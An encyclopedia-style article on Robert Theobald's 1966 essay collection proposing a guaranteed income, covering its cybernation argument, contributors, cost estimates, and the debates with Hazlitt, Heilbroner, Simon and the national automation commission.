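# Robert Theobald's The Guaranteed Income: Next Step in Economic Evolution? (1966)

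## The book, its editor and its contributors

*The Guaranteed Income: Next Step in Economic Evolution?* (1966) is a collection of essays that the economist Robert Theobald edited for the publisher Doubleday. Its subject is a proposal that the United States government should make sure everyone has enough money to live on, whether or not they work. Ten writers contributed, and Theobald wrote three of the pieces, including the preface. Doubleday published a paperback, *The Guaranteed Income*, in its Anchor Books series in 1967.

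Theobald based his case on a forecast that computers would soon run so much of industry that the economy could no longer offer a job to everyone who wanted one. Because most people got their income from a job, a growing number would have little to spend in a country able to produce more than ever. They would therefore need to get income some other way, and Theobald said the book's purpose was to present new principles "specifically designed to break the link between jobs and income". The journalist Henry Hazlitt, who attacked the book in *Income Without Work* (1966), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, noted that Theobald italicized those words. Theobald proposed a constitutional right to an income from the federal government for every citizen and for everyone who had lived in the country for five consecutive years. The book also expresses a hope, strongest in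 the chapter by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, that people would live better once nobody had to fear hunger, though at least one of the ten contributors doubted it.

### The vocabulary

Cybernation is the 1960s word for computers combined with self-regulating machines, able to run production with little human labour. Theobald did not coin the word, which was already in the title of Donald Michael's *Cybernation* (1962), but he insisted on it, and in *Cybernation and Human Rights* Theobald (1964) explained why "automation" was inadequate. Under automation, a block of metal went in at one end of a line of machines and came out at the other as a finished engine block. The line was fast but inflexible, which limited how many workers it could replace. A computer that makes decisions and controls the machines makes the system flexible, and a few people at the computers can run all of it. Theobald's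 argument depends on this difference, because if the new machines merely continued a century and a half of mechanisation, in which new jobs had kept turning up, that history would be a fair guide to what came next.

A guaranteed income is a government payment that keeps anyone's income from falling below a set floor, whether or not they work. In its simplest form, the government pays a family the difference between its income and the floor. A negative income tax also pays the poor, through the tax system, but the payment shrinks by only part of each dollar a household earns, so a household that earns more always ends up with more. Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed one in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962).

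Readers today are more likely to know of universal basic income, which goes to every adult, rich or poor. Arthur (2016), in a survey for the Australian Parliamentary Library, distinguishes it from the two older schemes because it has no means test, a check of a person's income and possessions before the state grants aid. He then qualifies this distinction with an example of Friedman's. If the state pays everyone 1,000 and taxes all earnings at 20 per cent, a person who earns *y* ends up with 0.8*y* + 1,000. Under a negative income tax with a threshold of 5,000 and a 20 per cent rate above and below it, the same person ends up with *y* − 0.2(*y* − 5,000), which is the same sum.

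By that definition Theobald's plan also has a means test, since the payment depends on a person's existing income. Its advocates disliked the official inquiry into each applicant's circumstances. Hazlitt reports that they considered the inquiry degrading and a nuisance to administer. He says they proposed instead that everyone fill in an income tax form and the government post a cheque for any shortfall.

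### Theobald before the book

Theobald's readers had seen these ideas before 1966. On 11 May 1963 *The Nation* devoted a whole issue to his nine-chapter essay, which was published later that year as the book *Free Men and Free Markets*. According to the magazine's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, he began with the textbook definition of economics as the art of distributing scarce resources and replied that the coming problem was abundance. He expected machines to free labour and capital on a huge scale, the gains to go to the rich, and unemployment to rise among the unskilled, older workers, young people looking for a first job and minorities. "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result," he wrote. He thought retraining and unemployment insurance were too piecemeal to help.

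Arthur brings out a second line of argument, which the title points to. A government that has to keep everyone in a job has to keep production rising, so it interferes in markets (Theobald's example was farming) and the public has to keep buying. Theobald called the result "a whirling dervish economy dependent on compulsive consumption". If people had an income whether or not they had jobs, the government could stop propping up production and leave the market alone. It is odd to propose a very large public payment partly as a way to reduce government interference, and the argument sounds a good deal like Friedman's. Theobald did not want the comparison. According to Evelyn Peel (1967), in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, a report for the Library of Congress, he said that Friedman wanted to return to unrestricted competition, whereas he himself wanted to move "forward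 into a new societal order".

In March 1964 Theobald signed *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that reached a much wider audience. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers, trade unionists and activists, sent it to President Lyndon Johnson. The printed version lists thirty-four names, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and Michael Harrington, who wrote about poverty in *The Other America*. The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that could destroy civilisation but could not win a war, and the worldwide demand for human rights. Most of the text is about cybernation.

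"The Triple Revolution" describes a cycle in which unemployment causes more unemployment. Americans get their share of what the country produces by holding jobs. People without jobs have very little to spend, so firms do not make the goods those people would have bought, and other workers lose their jobs in turn. More people lose their jobs as machines take over production. The link between jobs and income then becomes the main limit on an industry that could otherwise produce almost anything. The signers therefore asked for an unqualified commitment to give every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of the existing patchwork of programs from unemployment insurance to poor relief.

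Much of that circle would also describe an ordinary slump, which economists treated by raising demand until firms hired again. The signers knew this and answered that raising demand enough to do this got harder every year. They argued that cybernation would make the problem permanent, though they were not quite united on this point. For the transition, most of them wanted public works, up to a million units of low-cost housing a year and the training of an extra 100,000 teachers annually, all of which would create jobs. Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker, went further than the others and dissented in a footnote. They held that machines would take any new openings for conventional work, so the programme suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one.

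Lee White, an assistant special counsel to the president, replied for the White House on 6 April. He pointed to the war on poverty, to a new committee on the economic effects of changes in defence spending, and to a request that Congress set up a commission on technological change. He promised the memorandum "thoughtful consideration" but did not mention a right to an income. The press took more interest. According to a contemporary article in Modern Age, over five hundred newspapers and magazines discussed the document within about a year. Congress did set up the commission, which by Hazlitt's account supported guaranteed incomes in February 1966, less than two years after the White House reply.

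In August 1964 Theobald published his article on cybernation and human rights in the magazine Liberation. In it he wrote, in almost the same words as in the book, that no government agency, court or other organisation should have the power to suspend or limit the payments. The article also shows better than the memorandum how much he expected to follow from them. He called the guaranteed income the economic precondition for solving the real problems of the age, and listed what should come next. Students would draw a salary, perhaps from the age of fourteen, because studying was work. Everyone would get the best medical care regardless of income. Sellers would have to refund some multiple of the price of goods that did not live up to their claims. Anyone who sold to the public would have to sell to all comers, which Theobald saw as the only complete answer to racial discrimination in trade.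 Publicly paid lawyers would take up individuals' cases against corporations and the state. Several of these proposals have nothing to do with computers, and a reader could accept them, or the income itself, while thinking the forecast about jobs wrong.

Other economists were slower to accept a guaranteed income, and Robert Heilbroner, who wrote *The Worldly Philosophers*, accepted it only in part. He dismissed Theobald's proposal in 1963 as "a cute idea", signed *The Triple Revolution* the following year, and wrote in March 1966 that he would not object to a guaranteed income in the long run, but that the long run was still far away. Theobald (1966) listed these positions in a letter to the New York Review of Books and told Heilbroner to make up his mind.

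### The contributors

Some of Theobald's co-authors came from well outside economics. Among the ten were:

- Robert Theobald, the editor, who argued from cybernation to a constitutional right to an income and called his own plan Basic Economic Security.
- Erich Fromm, who considered what would happen to people's minds and habits once the threat of starvation was gone.
- Edward Schwartz, who wanted a federal "family security benefit" high enough to lift every household out of poverty.
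- Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist of media, who wrote about money and work in an age of electronic communication.
- William Vogt, an ecologist who had warned of overpopulation since the 1940s and who expected bad results from the whole scheme.

Hazlitt complained that nearly all the contributors seemed to believe that machines were destroying jobs, or soon would. Schwartz was an exception. Peel states plainly that Schwartz, unlike Theobald, was not concerned with cybernation or with any need to separate work from income. Schwartz thought a guaranteed allowance was the only proper treatment of poverty, and that it should be an absolute right. His contribution included estimates of what three different levels of guarantee would cost (Hazlitt quotes them without naming their author, and Peel gives the same three figures as Schwartz's). Theobald agreed that the allowance should be an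 absolute right, and both men saw work incentives mainly as a way of making the scheme acceptable to the public. But they had different reasons for wanting it. If jobs for all turned out to be possible, Theobald would lose the premise on which most of his case rests, while Schwartz's case would be unaffected because there would still be poor people.

Peel draws a similar line between Theobald and the supporters of a negative income tax. They saw the payment as a way to help a minority of the population, whereas Theobald saw it as a central feature of a society, only just emerging, in which many people would never hold a job. Hazlitt says that several of the guaranteed income's advocates traced their idea to Friedman's more modest plan and had simply enlarged it. That cannot be true of all of them, because Fromm (1966), in *The Psychological Aspects of the Guaranteed Income*, cites his own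 discussion of a "universal subsistence guarantee" in *The Sane Society*, published in 1955, seven years before Friedman's book.

Fromm accepted Theobald's forecast, but only in passing, remarking that a growing part of the population already had no work. His main reason for supporting a guaranteed income was freedom, since people who are safe from starvation cannot be forced to accept whatever terms they are offered. He was less satisfied with the plan than Theobald was. He thought cash alone would leave people as greedy for goods as before, and suggested that the state might instead make necessities free, starting with bread. He conceded that this was probably more radical than the other authors' method and would be harder to accept.

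McLuhan's chapter, *Guaranteed Income in the Electric Age* (1966), starts even further from the topic of a guaranteed income. In passages quoted in William Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, McLuhan presents electronics as an extension of the human nervous system, where earlier tools had extended the body. Electricity moves information, he argues, and information becomes direct power over production and selling. Although the book proposes giving everyone money, he also argues in another passage Kuhns collects that money was never devised for "electric speeds of transactions" and cannot last indefinitely as a single uniform system.

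Vogt disagreed the most. He feared that the payments would cause more population growth, and he asked who would do the unpleasant jobs once nobody needed the wages. Hazlitt, who had little good to say about anyone else in the volume, quoted him approvingly.

Theobald deserves credit for printing a range of opinion, and the notice in Kirkus Reviews gave the book some credit for it. The anonymous reviewer called it a "thoughtful symposium", contrasted Fromm's hopes with Vogt's fears, and judged that the book leaned positive overall but was still a considered treatment of an advanced idea. The reviewer also picked up two arguments that are easy to miss amid the talk of computers: that a guaranteed income would help private enterprise, and that it would be only the latest of several reorganisations by which Western societies had learned to distribute a growing output. The second is presumably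 what "evolution" in the subtitle refers to. The notice dates the book to 14 January 1965, but library catalogues and the publication note on Fromm's chapter give 1966, so the year in the notice is probably a misprint.

Hazlitt's essay followed that July. He thought the contributors were sincere and well-intentioned but did not understand much economics. He began with their fear of machines, which he considered a mistake people had been making since the Industrial Revolution.

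## Whether automation would end jobs for all

Theobald could have granted Hazlitt the whole history of the Industrial Revolution, because he believed that computers had broken with it. Earlier machines had replaced muscle, and the workers they displaced moved to tasks that needed a mind. Cybernation would replace minds as well. From there his argument runs in four steps:

1. Machines take over most of production.
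2. The people they displace cannot find other work at a socially acceptable wage.
3. Most people's income comes from a job.
4. Industry can therefore produce an abundance that it cannot sell, while people who want the goods stay poor, unless they get an income some other way.

### Unemployment and unemployability

In his 1964 article on cybernation, Theobald predicted that machines would take over all repetitive production tasks, physical and mental, "in the relatively near future". He repeated an estimate, from authorities he did not name, that ordinary work might eventually need only 10 per cent of the labour force, or even 2 per cent. A large proportion of Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s, he wrote, had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job. He compared this to the lifting of the curse of Adam.

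The argument depends mostly on its second step. Ordinary unemployment comes from too little demand. Firms lack orders for work the unemployed could do, and they hire again when spending picks up. Theobald was describing something better called unemployability, in which no employer wants a person's skills at a decent wage, however strong demand is. A government can reduce ordinary unemployment by spending more or cutting taxes, but if Theobald was right about unemployability, extra spending would mostly lead firms to buy more machines instead of hiring these people.

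Theobald thought that anyone competing with the new machines needed at least a high school diploma, but the Department of Labor expected as many as 30 per cent of students to drop out during the decade. Teenage unemployment had reached 17 per cent in 1963, and 27 per cent among black teenagers. The official count of 3.6 million jobless left out people who had given up looking, and he put the true number at around eight million. He argued that most of those who gave up would never return to the labor force, because an older worker who called himself retired could lose social security by taking a job, and a man on relief had usually used up everything he owned to qualify. So when the unemployment rate fell to 5.1 per cent in 1964, he attributed the fall more to people giving up than to recovery.

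To support the last two steps, Theobald pointed to idle capacity. He estimated that the country could have produced some $60 billion more in goods and services if people had had the money to buy them. That figure does not help much in choosing between the two diagnoses, because factories also stand idle in an ordinary slump. A better test is to raise demand and see whether employers hire the people Theobald thought would stay jobless. The tax cut Congress passed in early 1964 was close to such a test.

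Marshall McLuhan accepted the first step but denied that the rest followed. His chapter in the book treats information as a direct power over production. In *Understanding Media* (1964), in a passage that Kuhns collects, he called alarm about unemployment folly. He argued that the same automation that draws workers out of industry makes learning the main kind of production, so that people will earn their living by being paid to learn. He also thought jobs themselves were temporary. In *The Medium is The Massage*, he traced them to the splitting up of work between the fifteenth century and the twentieth, and expected them to merge again into broader roles resembling teaching and learning. He does not say who would pay for all this learning, and some of his facts were doubtful. He wrote that teachers were already the largest group of employees in the American economy, but by Heilbroner's figure,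 schools and colleges then employed roughly 2 per cent of workers.

### The exchange in The New York Review of Books

In March 1966 Heilbroner reviewed Theobald's book beside *The Shape of Automation* by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. He thought Theobald was wrong about the present, because jobs were plentiful, and Simon was wrong about the future, because people would have enough of everything and stop buying more.

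Daniel Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, an essay for the Wilson Quarterly, quotes the disputed passage. Simon had forecast an average family income of $28,000 in the early twenty-first century, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner doubled this every twenty years, to $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 a century on, and thought that demand would reach a ceiling long before then, unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium". (His doubling requires growth of about 3.5 per cent a year, more than the 3 per cent he attributed to Simon.) A ceiling would affect jobs because the hours of labour an economy needs equal its output divided by output per hour. If output stops growing while output per hour rises by 3 per cent a year, the hours needed fall by half in about 23 years.

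The New York Review of Books printed Simon's answer on 26 May. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but denied that they had displaced them from the labour market. Unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling after half a century of technical progress at nearly the current pace. He said this showed that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment. He also asked whether Heilbroner would really have difficulty spending $14,000 a year, the average income he expected for 1986, or even $28,000 in 2006. He suspected Heilbroner was worried about what other people would do with the money. He wrote that the problems of that generation and the next would be problems of scarcity.

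Simon thought at least as highly of computers as Theobald did. The sociologist Daniel Bell, defending his sceptical review of the automation literature in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, reported that Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. Simon expected computers to think, but he also expected firms to use people where the computers' advantage was smallest. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, a firm would employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand staff and more stenographers. Total employment would still depend on demand. This is a good answer to the claim that people will have nothing left to do, but a weaker answer to Theobald's second step, which is about pay, because a stenographer who is a hundred times slower than a machine may keep a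 job only by accepting very low pay.

Simon also mocked the whole picture in *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent. He listed Heilbroner among the "criers of alarm", who foresaw a public that would eat until it vomited yet, being jobless, could not buy food. The joke works against anyone who predicts both for the same people. Theobald's fourth step is at least consistent, because it predicts full warehouses for sellers and no wages for their customers.

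In a letter printed in the same issue as Simon's, Theobald complained that nobody could side with both those who wanted to prepare and those who wanted to wait and see. He also predicted that by the time a small child then in Head Start, the new federal preschool programme, went to college, the world would have changed enough to startle even the radicals of 1966.

Heilbroner replied to both Theobald and Simon in The New York Review of Books. He disagreed with Theobald only about the time-scale. He wished he could believe the prediction about the child in Head Start, but thought it would take longer. He gave Simon a more careful argument than the one about vomiting. Workers leaving farms and factories had gone into services because people wanted more services as they grew richer and because service work had been slow to mechanize. He thought it was now about to be mechanized too. He admitted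 that displaced workers might find still other services to perform, but guessed that technology would displace them there as well. The remedies would then be public jobs, shorter hours and earlier retirement. This displacement could happen without any ceiling on demand, but it would happen faster with one, and he expected a ceiling in "50 to 75 years".

Hazlitt also proposed shorter hours. If the economy could produce everything anyone wanted in half the time, he wrote that July, everybody could work mornings only, instead of half the population working forty hours a week to keep the other half idle. The historical record partly supported him. Average hours in the American economy had fallen by about a quarter since 1909, from roughly 2,660 a year to 2,000, so workers had already been sharing out the work in this way for decades. The proposal deals well with a general shortage of work, but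 it does little for people whom employers do not want to hire, since shortening the working day would not make them more employable.

### The Commission's finding

Congress's commission, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, had fourteen members, including Bell, the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther. In their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), they rejected the view that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete. If machines were replacing workers on the scale Theobald described, output per hour should have been rising sharply. Outside farming, its growth had increased only from about 2 per cent a year before the Second World War to 2.5 per cent after it.

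Ben Seligman, an economist alarmed by automation, had used similar figures in his Commentary article *Automation and the State*. With productivity rising by 3.6 per cent a year and 60 million people in the private labour force, he calculated that the country needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to offset productivity gains, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. The Commission calculated how fast output had to grow. To keep unemployment level, output had to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, minus any fall in working hours. For the coming years that meant growth of more than 4 per cent a year, a pace the country had seldom kept up for long. But the Commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on "passive public policy", and calculated that an extra 0.4 per cent of growth a year would have stopped it rising. It concluded that "technology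 eliminates jobs, not work".

They also had results from the tax cut. In 1965 unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent, while among college graduates it fell only from 1.5 to 1.4. Theobald's second step predicts the reverse. The fall can't be explained by discouraged workers giving up the search for jobs, since total employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965. The Commission pictured the labour market as a queue in which schooling and race decide a person's place. Employers start with the applicants they like best and go further back as demand rises. Some people waited a long time for work. Farm employment had dropped from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left, the members wrote, had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

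That December a reviewer of the Commission's work in The New York Review of Books made the best case that Theobald's second step could still come true, by comparing workers to horses. The United States had about twenty million working horses in 1910. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would have found decades of steady growth and recommended more demand. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced the horses, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved their jobs. Higher wages, in the form of oats, would only have sped this up. The reviewer noted that David Ricardo had reached the same conclusion about human labourers in 1821, after first believing the opposite. But voters would never let people suffer the horses' fate, the reviewer added, so the real question was how to divide the national income between workers and the owners of machines. The comparison shows that higher demand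 need not always save jobs, but it gives no reason to think that machines capable of replacing human workers on that scale had arrived by 1966.

### Jobs and incomes since 1966

Automation had not ended jobs for all by the 2020s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American civilian employment rose from about 73 million in 1966 to more than 160 million in the 2020s. Much of the increase came from population growth, but the share of adults with a job also rose, from about 57 to about 60 per cent, because so many women took paid work. The Bureau has also followed a sample of Americans born between 1957 and 1964, who belong to the generation that Theobald expected to go without ordinary jobs. They held an average of more than twelve jobs each between the ages of 18 and 54.

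The Commission's forecast was less accurate. The Commission projected 88.7 million jobs for 1975, but the country had about 86 million, with unemployment at 8.5 per cent after a deep recession. The projection had assumed that the government would keep unemployment at 3 per cent, so the shortfall reflects economic policy more than automation.

Simon was right about jobs, but his income forecasts were far too high. The $14,000 he forecast for 1986 is about $47,000 in 1986 prices, when the median family had about $29,500. The $28,000 he forecast for 2006 is about $174,000 in 2006 prices, while the median family had about $58,000. He was forecasting averages, which very high incomes pull upwards, but even the average in 2006 was below $80,000. Heilbroner's ceiling has therefore not been properly tested, since most families did not get near the incomes at which he expected them to stop buying.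 His range of 50 to 75 years runs from 2016 to 2041.

Theobald's second step fits the evidence better for men with little schooling. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for those who had not finished high school. The proportion of men outside the formal labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 per cent. Akst explains that men who lost factory jobs often left the workforce for good, much as Theobald had warned. But trade, immigration and competition from women entering work also played a part, and some of the men had retired early.

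Evidence from 2026 shows that young workers in the occupations most exposed to artificial intelligence have lost ground relative to their peers, but researchers have not found a broad fall in employment. These results bear mainly on the second step. They are consistent with an early stage of employers ceasing to want beginners' skills, but also with young people moving into other work, as displaced workers did after 1966. To establish unemployability, researchers would have to show that those young people cannot find decently paid jobs elsewhere even when demand is strong.

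## Income as an unconditional right: the plan, its cost and its critics

Theobald wanted a guaranteed income that would be much harder to undo than an ordinary welfare programme, which Congress could create one year and cut the next. His reason had more to do with power than with computers. Even a correct forecast about jobs would show only that people would need money from somewhere, and ordinary welfare could supply it.

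### The constitutional right

Under Theobald's plan, citizens and five-year residents would have a right to enough federal money "to live with dignity", and no agency or court could suspend it. In a passage reprinted in Hazlitt's essay for FEE, Theobald wrote that a government able to withdraw these incomes would have power over people's freedom and, in practice, over whether they lived. Someone living on a federal cheque could not look for another payer the way a worker can look for another employer, and Theobald expected a great many people to depend on these cheques.

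Theobald traced the idea to Thomas Jefferson. According to Peel, he took from Jefferson the view that people are free only if they can support themselves from their own land. There was no longer enough land for everyone, so Theobald proposed a right to a share of what machines produced.

Officials did use welfare to control people at the time. For instance, Alabama refused aid to children whose mother was sleeping with a man, whether or not he supported them, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *King v. Smith* in June 1968. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required officials to hold a hearing before cutting off anyone's welfare. Two weeks later, it let Maryland cap family grants at about $250 a month regardless of family size. Recipients had gained some protection against arbitrary officials, which was much of what Theobald wanted, but no right to an income.

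Theobald's wording also leaves open who decides how much money dignity requires. If Congress decides, it can weaken the right without suspending anyone's payment, by leaving the amount unchanged while prices rise. Theobald suggested raising the payments by at least 5 per cent a year to keep up with prices and productivity. But between 1967 and 1981 consumer prices rose by about 172 per cent. Payments raised by the minimum would have grown by 98 per cent, losing more than a quarter of their purchasing power.

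### Basic Economic Security

Theobald's own plan, Basic Economic Security, starts from the exemptions in the income tax, the amounts a taxpayer may earn free of tax for each member of the family. He held that the exemptions were originally meant to keep the tax off money people needed for a reasonable standard of living, and that wartime taxes and inflation had left them far too low. He wanted to raise them to $1,050 for an adult and $650 for a child. If a family's income fell below the total of its exemptions, the government would pay the whole difference.

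For two adults and two children the floor is 2 × $1,050 + 2 × $650 = $3,400. If they earn $2,000, the government pays the missing $1,400 plus a premium of 10 per cent of their earnings, or $200, which brings them to $3,600. They are only $200 better off than if they earned nothing, because their payment is $1,800 smaller. The household loses 90 cents of its payment for each extra dollar it earns, a reduction rate of 90 per cent. Theobald saw little point in a stronger incentive to look for jobs that he expected not to exist. He added the premium partly for fairness, and later conceded that some of the negative income tax proposals did the same thing less clumsily.

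These sums are probably not from the 1966 book. Peel says Theobald began with $1,000 and $600, which would give the same family $3,200, and later raised the figures. Her notes on the plan cite a paper he gave at a Chamber of Commerce symposium that December, months after the book came out.

Because the plan pays per person, large households would fare better than small ones. The official poverty line for 1964 was $3,130 for a nonfarm family of four, and Theobald's plan would give such a family $270 more than that. A person living alone would get $1,050, almost a third below the $1,540 needed. Theobald called the amounts minimum subsistence, but he also expected the payments to gradually replace public assistance and Social Security. Some people would have lost by the exchange, such as blind people on public assistance, who were already getting an average of $1,105 a year. Families with dependent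 children would have gained a great deal, since their aid averaged $420 per person and Theobald's plan would give a family of four an average of $850 per person.

### The rival plans and the bill

Under a plan with a single reduction rate, a household's total income is the floor plus whatever part of its earnings it keeps. The payment falls to zero at the break-even income, which equals the floor divided by the reduction rate. For a family of four, the plans that Peel describes work out as follows:

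| Plan | Total with no earnings | Total with $2,000 earned | Reduction rate | Break-even income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | $1,500 | $2,500 | 50% | $3,000 |
| Theobald | $3,400 | $3,600 | 90% | about $3,780 |
| Schwartz (later version) | $3,200 | $4,200 | 50% | $6,400 |

It is hard to combine a high floor, a strong work incentive and a low cost, because a high floor with a low reduction rate pushes the break-even income up into the middle class and raises the cost. Friedman accepted a floor of less than half the poverty line to keep the incentive and the low cost, while Theobald gave up nearly all of the incentive to keep a high floor. Schwartz thought Friedman had sacrificed the scheme's purpose to preserve incentives, and his own later version has both a high floor and a 50 per cent rate. But its break-even income of $6,400 was close to the 1964 median family income of $6,569,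 so nearly half the families in the country would have been eligible for something, at least if most of them were about the size for which the break-even figure was calculated.

Schwartz had begun more cautiously. In July 1964 he proposed a floor of $3,000 and let the family keep less and less of each further thousand dollars it earned, until the payment ran out at $4,000. A presidential commission would set the floor according to the family's size, its members' ages and where they lived. He also worried about people with low incomes and large fortunes, and suggested counting a minimum return on their capital as income, even if they had not drawn it, or refusing payment to anyone whose net worth was above a limit. Either remedy would bring back part of the inquiry into people's possessions that a guaranteed income was supposed to abolish.

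Peel gives his estimates of the gross annual cost, before any savings from closing other programmes. A floor of $3,000 would cost $11 billion, one of about $4,000 would cost $23 billion, and one of $5,000 would cost $38 billion. She thinks he based them on the earlier version, with its rising reduction rate, so the later version would presumably have cost more than $11 billion. The federal government expected to raise $51.4 billion from personal income tax in the 1966 fiscal year. The $3,000 floor would have taken about a fifth of that, roughly what the 1964 tax cut had given back to taxpayers, and the $5,000 floor about three-quarters.

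Peel reports no cost estimate for Theobald's plan. Theobald would pay a family of four about as much as Schwartz's first version would ($1,600 against Schwartz's $1,700 if the family earns $2,000), so about $11 billion is a reasonable guess for the plan's cost in 1966. That guess would be too low for the America Theobald expected. Payments to ten million families of four with no earnings would come to $34 billion a year, and fewer wage earners would be paying tax.

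### Hazlitt's attack

Hazlitt's sixteen-page essay appeared in the July 1966 issue of The Freeman, FEE's monthly magazine. It begins by wrongly stating that Congress's commission on automation had recommended guaranteed incomes for all, which made the idea look closer to becoming law than it was. As Peel's quotation from its report shows, the Commission had asked Congress to give "serious study" to a minimum income allowance or negative income tax and, if it found such a programme feasible, to move towards an adequate income floor by stages. Hazlitt was more accurate about the president's economic advisers, who had called payments of this kind the most direct way to reduce poverty, though they too asked only for further exploration.

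His main argument was that people would stop working. He imagined a married man with two children who earns $2,500 a year from a nasty, irregular job. If the guaranteed income were set at the poverty line of $3,130, the man would get a cheque for $630. He would be pleased at first, but would soon realise that he could quit and get the full $3,130 without working.

Hazlitt was describing a plan that only fills the gap, whereas Theobald's also pays the premium. With the same floor, the man would receive another $250 on top of his $630, for a total income of $3,380, so quitting would cost him $250 a year. That is far too little to rescue the plan. If he works forty hours a week for fifty weeks, he earns $1.25 an hour, then the federal minimum wage, and would keep only twelve and a half cents of it. Bus fares and lunches could easily use that up. With a 50 per cent reduction rate, quitting would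 cost him $1,250, but the break-even income would rise to $6,260. Hazlitt also saw this problem and pointed out that a government could hardly tax families below that level while subsidising them. Whether people actually behave like the man in his example is a question for experiments, which began soon afterwards.

He also argued that most of the money would have to come from ordinary workers, because income tax rates above 50 per cent were bringing in only about $250 million a year and people earning less than $15,000 received three-quarters of all personal income. He expected the higher taxes to discourage them from working as well. This is a strong objection to the $38 billion version but a much weaker one to the $11 billion version, since taxpayers had been paying about that much more until 1964. He rejected the lower figure as unrealistic because Schwartz had assumed nobody would work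 less.

Hazlitt also did not believe that the new payment would replace the old programmes. In the 1930s, he wrote, politicians had promised that unemployment insurance and Social Security would do away with the need for relief, yet spending on public assistance rose from $657 million in 1936 to $4,736 million in 1963. The rise is less striking because the whole economy had grown about as fast, and public assistance took roughly three-quarters of one per cent of national output in both years. Still, relief had not gone away, and he was right that every existing programme had people who would fight for it. He expected pressure to expand the new payment instead. Low earners would demand to keep their wages on top of it, then those just above them would complain, and the only stopping place that seemed fair would be to pay everybody the full amount whatever they earned. He meant this as a warning,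 but advocates of a universal basic income now ask for much the same thing.

He also objected to the right itself, regardless of these figures, arguing that one person's right always implies an obligation on somebody else. A creditor's right to be paid on a certain day, for example, obliges the debtor to pay him. A right to an income, whether or not one is willing to work, is therefore a claim on part of what others have earned. He thought Theobald had hidden this by saying that "the government" would pay.

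The principle is sound, but it does not rule out a right to an income. A defendant's right to a jury also obliges other people to give up time and pay taxes. Hazlitt needed a further premise, that the taxed income belongs entirely to the person who earned it, and he supplied it by saying that under capitalism each of us tends in the long run to get what he creates. Theobald, arguing from Jefferson, denied this. It was not obvious to Jefferson that a man without land could be free. Similarly, if machines do most of the producing, it is not obvious that the whole product belongs to the people who own or mind them. Hazlitt would have replied, correctly in 1966, that machines were not doing most of the producing.

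His argument that real income consists of goods was stronger. Under a constitutional guarantee, the Treasury would have to send out cheques, but nobody would have to produce the goods the cheques were meant to buy. If enough people stopped working, the payments would go out in full and buy very little.

### Inflation, and an objection from the left

A socialist version of this worry had already appeared in Partisan Review's *New Radicalism* (1965), a running debate in which the journalist Nat Hentoff had taken up the proposals in Theobald's earlier book, *Free Men and Free Markets*. The critic, probably the economist Stephen Rousseas, thought Theobald had misunderstood the word "scarcity". To an economist, it means that resources have other uses and somebody must choose among them, which is as true of a rich country as of a poor one. The critic did not accept farm surpluses as proof that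 scarcity was over, and attributed them to the Senate, where thinly populated farm states have as many votes as New York.

His prediction of inflation follows from this. When factories are idle, extra spending raises output. Once everyone who wants a job has one, output can grow only as fast as productivity, which he expected to grow slowly because services, which are hard to automate, made up a growing share of the economy. He found nothing in Theobald's scheme to keep spending in line with output, so prices would rise until the basic income no longer lifted anyone out of poverty. The government would then raise both the basic income and Theobald's separate guarantee for the middle classes, and prices would rise again.

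Whether the plan causes inflation depends largely on where the money comes from. If the government raises $11 billion in taxes from people who would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and gives it to people who spend all of it, total spending rises by $1.1 billion, very little in an economy that was then producing roughly $700 billion a year. If the government borrows or creates the money at a time of full employment, the critic is right. Prices could also rise if people leave the worst-paid jobs and employers have to offer more to fill them, which Peel lists among the standard objections. Theobald made the same charge against his opponents, arguing that the government could not reach full employment and keep money stable.

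In the next issue of Partisan Review, a contributor raised a different fear, that the haves could use such a plan to buy off the have-nots, who would lose any part in production. The contributor thought the plan could fit into a totalitarian state like the one in *Brave New World*. Hazlitt had also warned of totalitarianism, but he thought it would grow out of breaking the connection between effort and reward. Theobald's constitutional guarantee doesn't answer either fear very well. It protects a person's cheque, but people who do no work cannot strike, so they could seek a larger share only by voting.

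### The 1968 hearing and Nixon's plan

Hazlitt and Theobald had appeared on opposite sides at the Chamber of Commerce symposium in 1966, where Friedman also spoke for his own plan. On 25 June 1968 they testified together before a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Theobald answered the charge that his plan would destroy the incentive to work by saying that existing welfare took away nearly every dollar a recipient earned.

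On the whole that was true. Under most relief programmes officials cut the payment by a dollar for every dollar of wages, so a family on relief would have been slightly better off under Theobald's 90 per cent rate. But in 1967 Congress required states to let families with dependent children keep the first $30 of monthly earnings and a third of the rest, by July 1969. A mother who earned $2,000 spread evenly over the year would keep about $907, against $200 under Theobald's plan. Theobald's reply also did not address the people who most worried Hazlitt. The man with the nasty job was not on relief and lost no benefits by working. Theobald's plan would have given him more money, but it would also have reduced his payment by 90 cents for each dollar he earned, a reduction he had never faced before.

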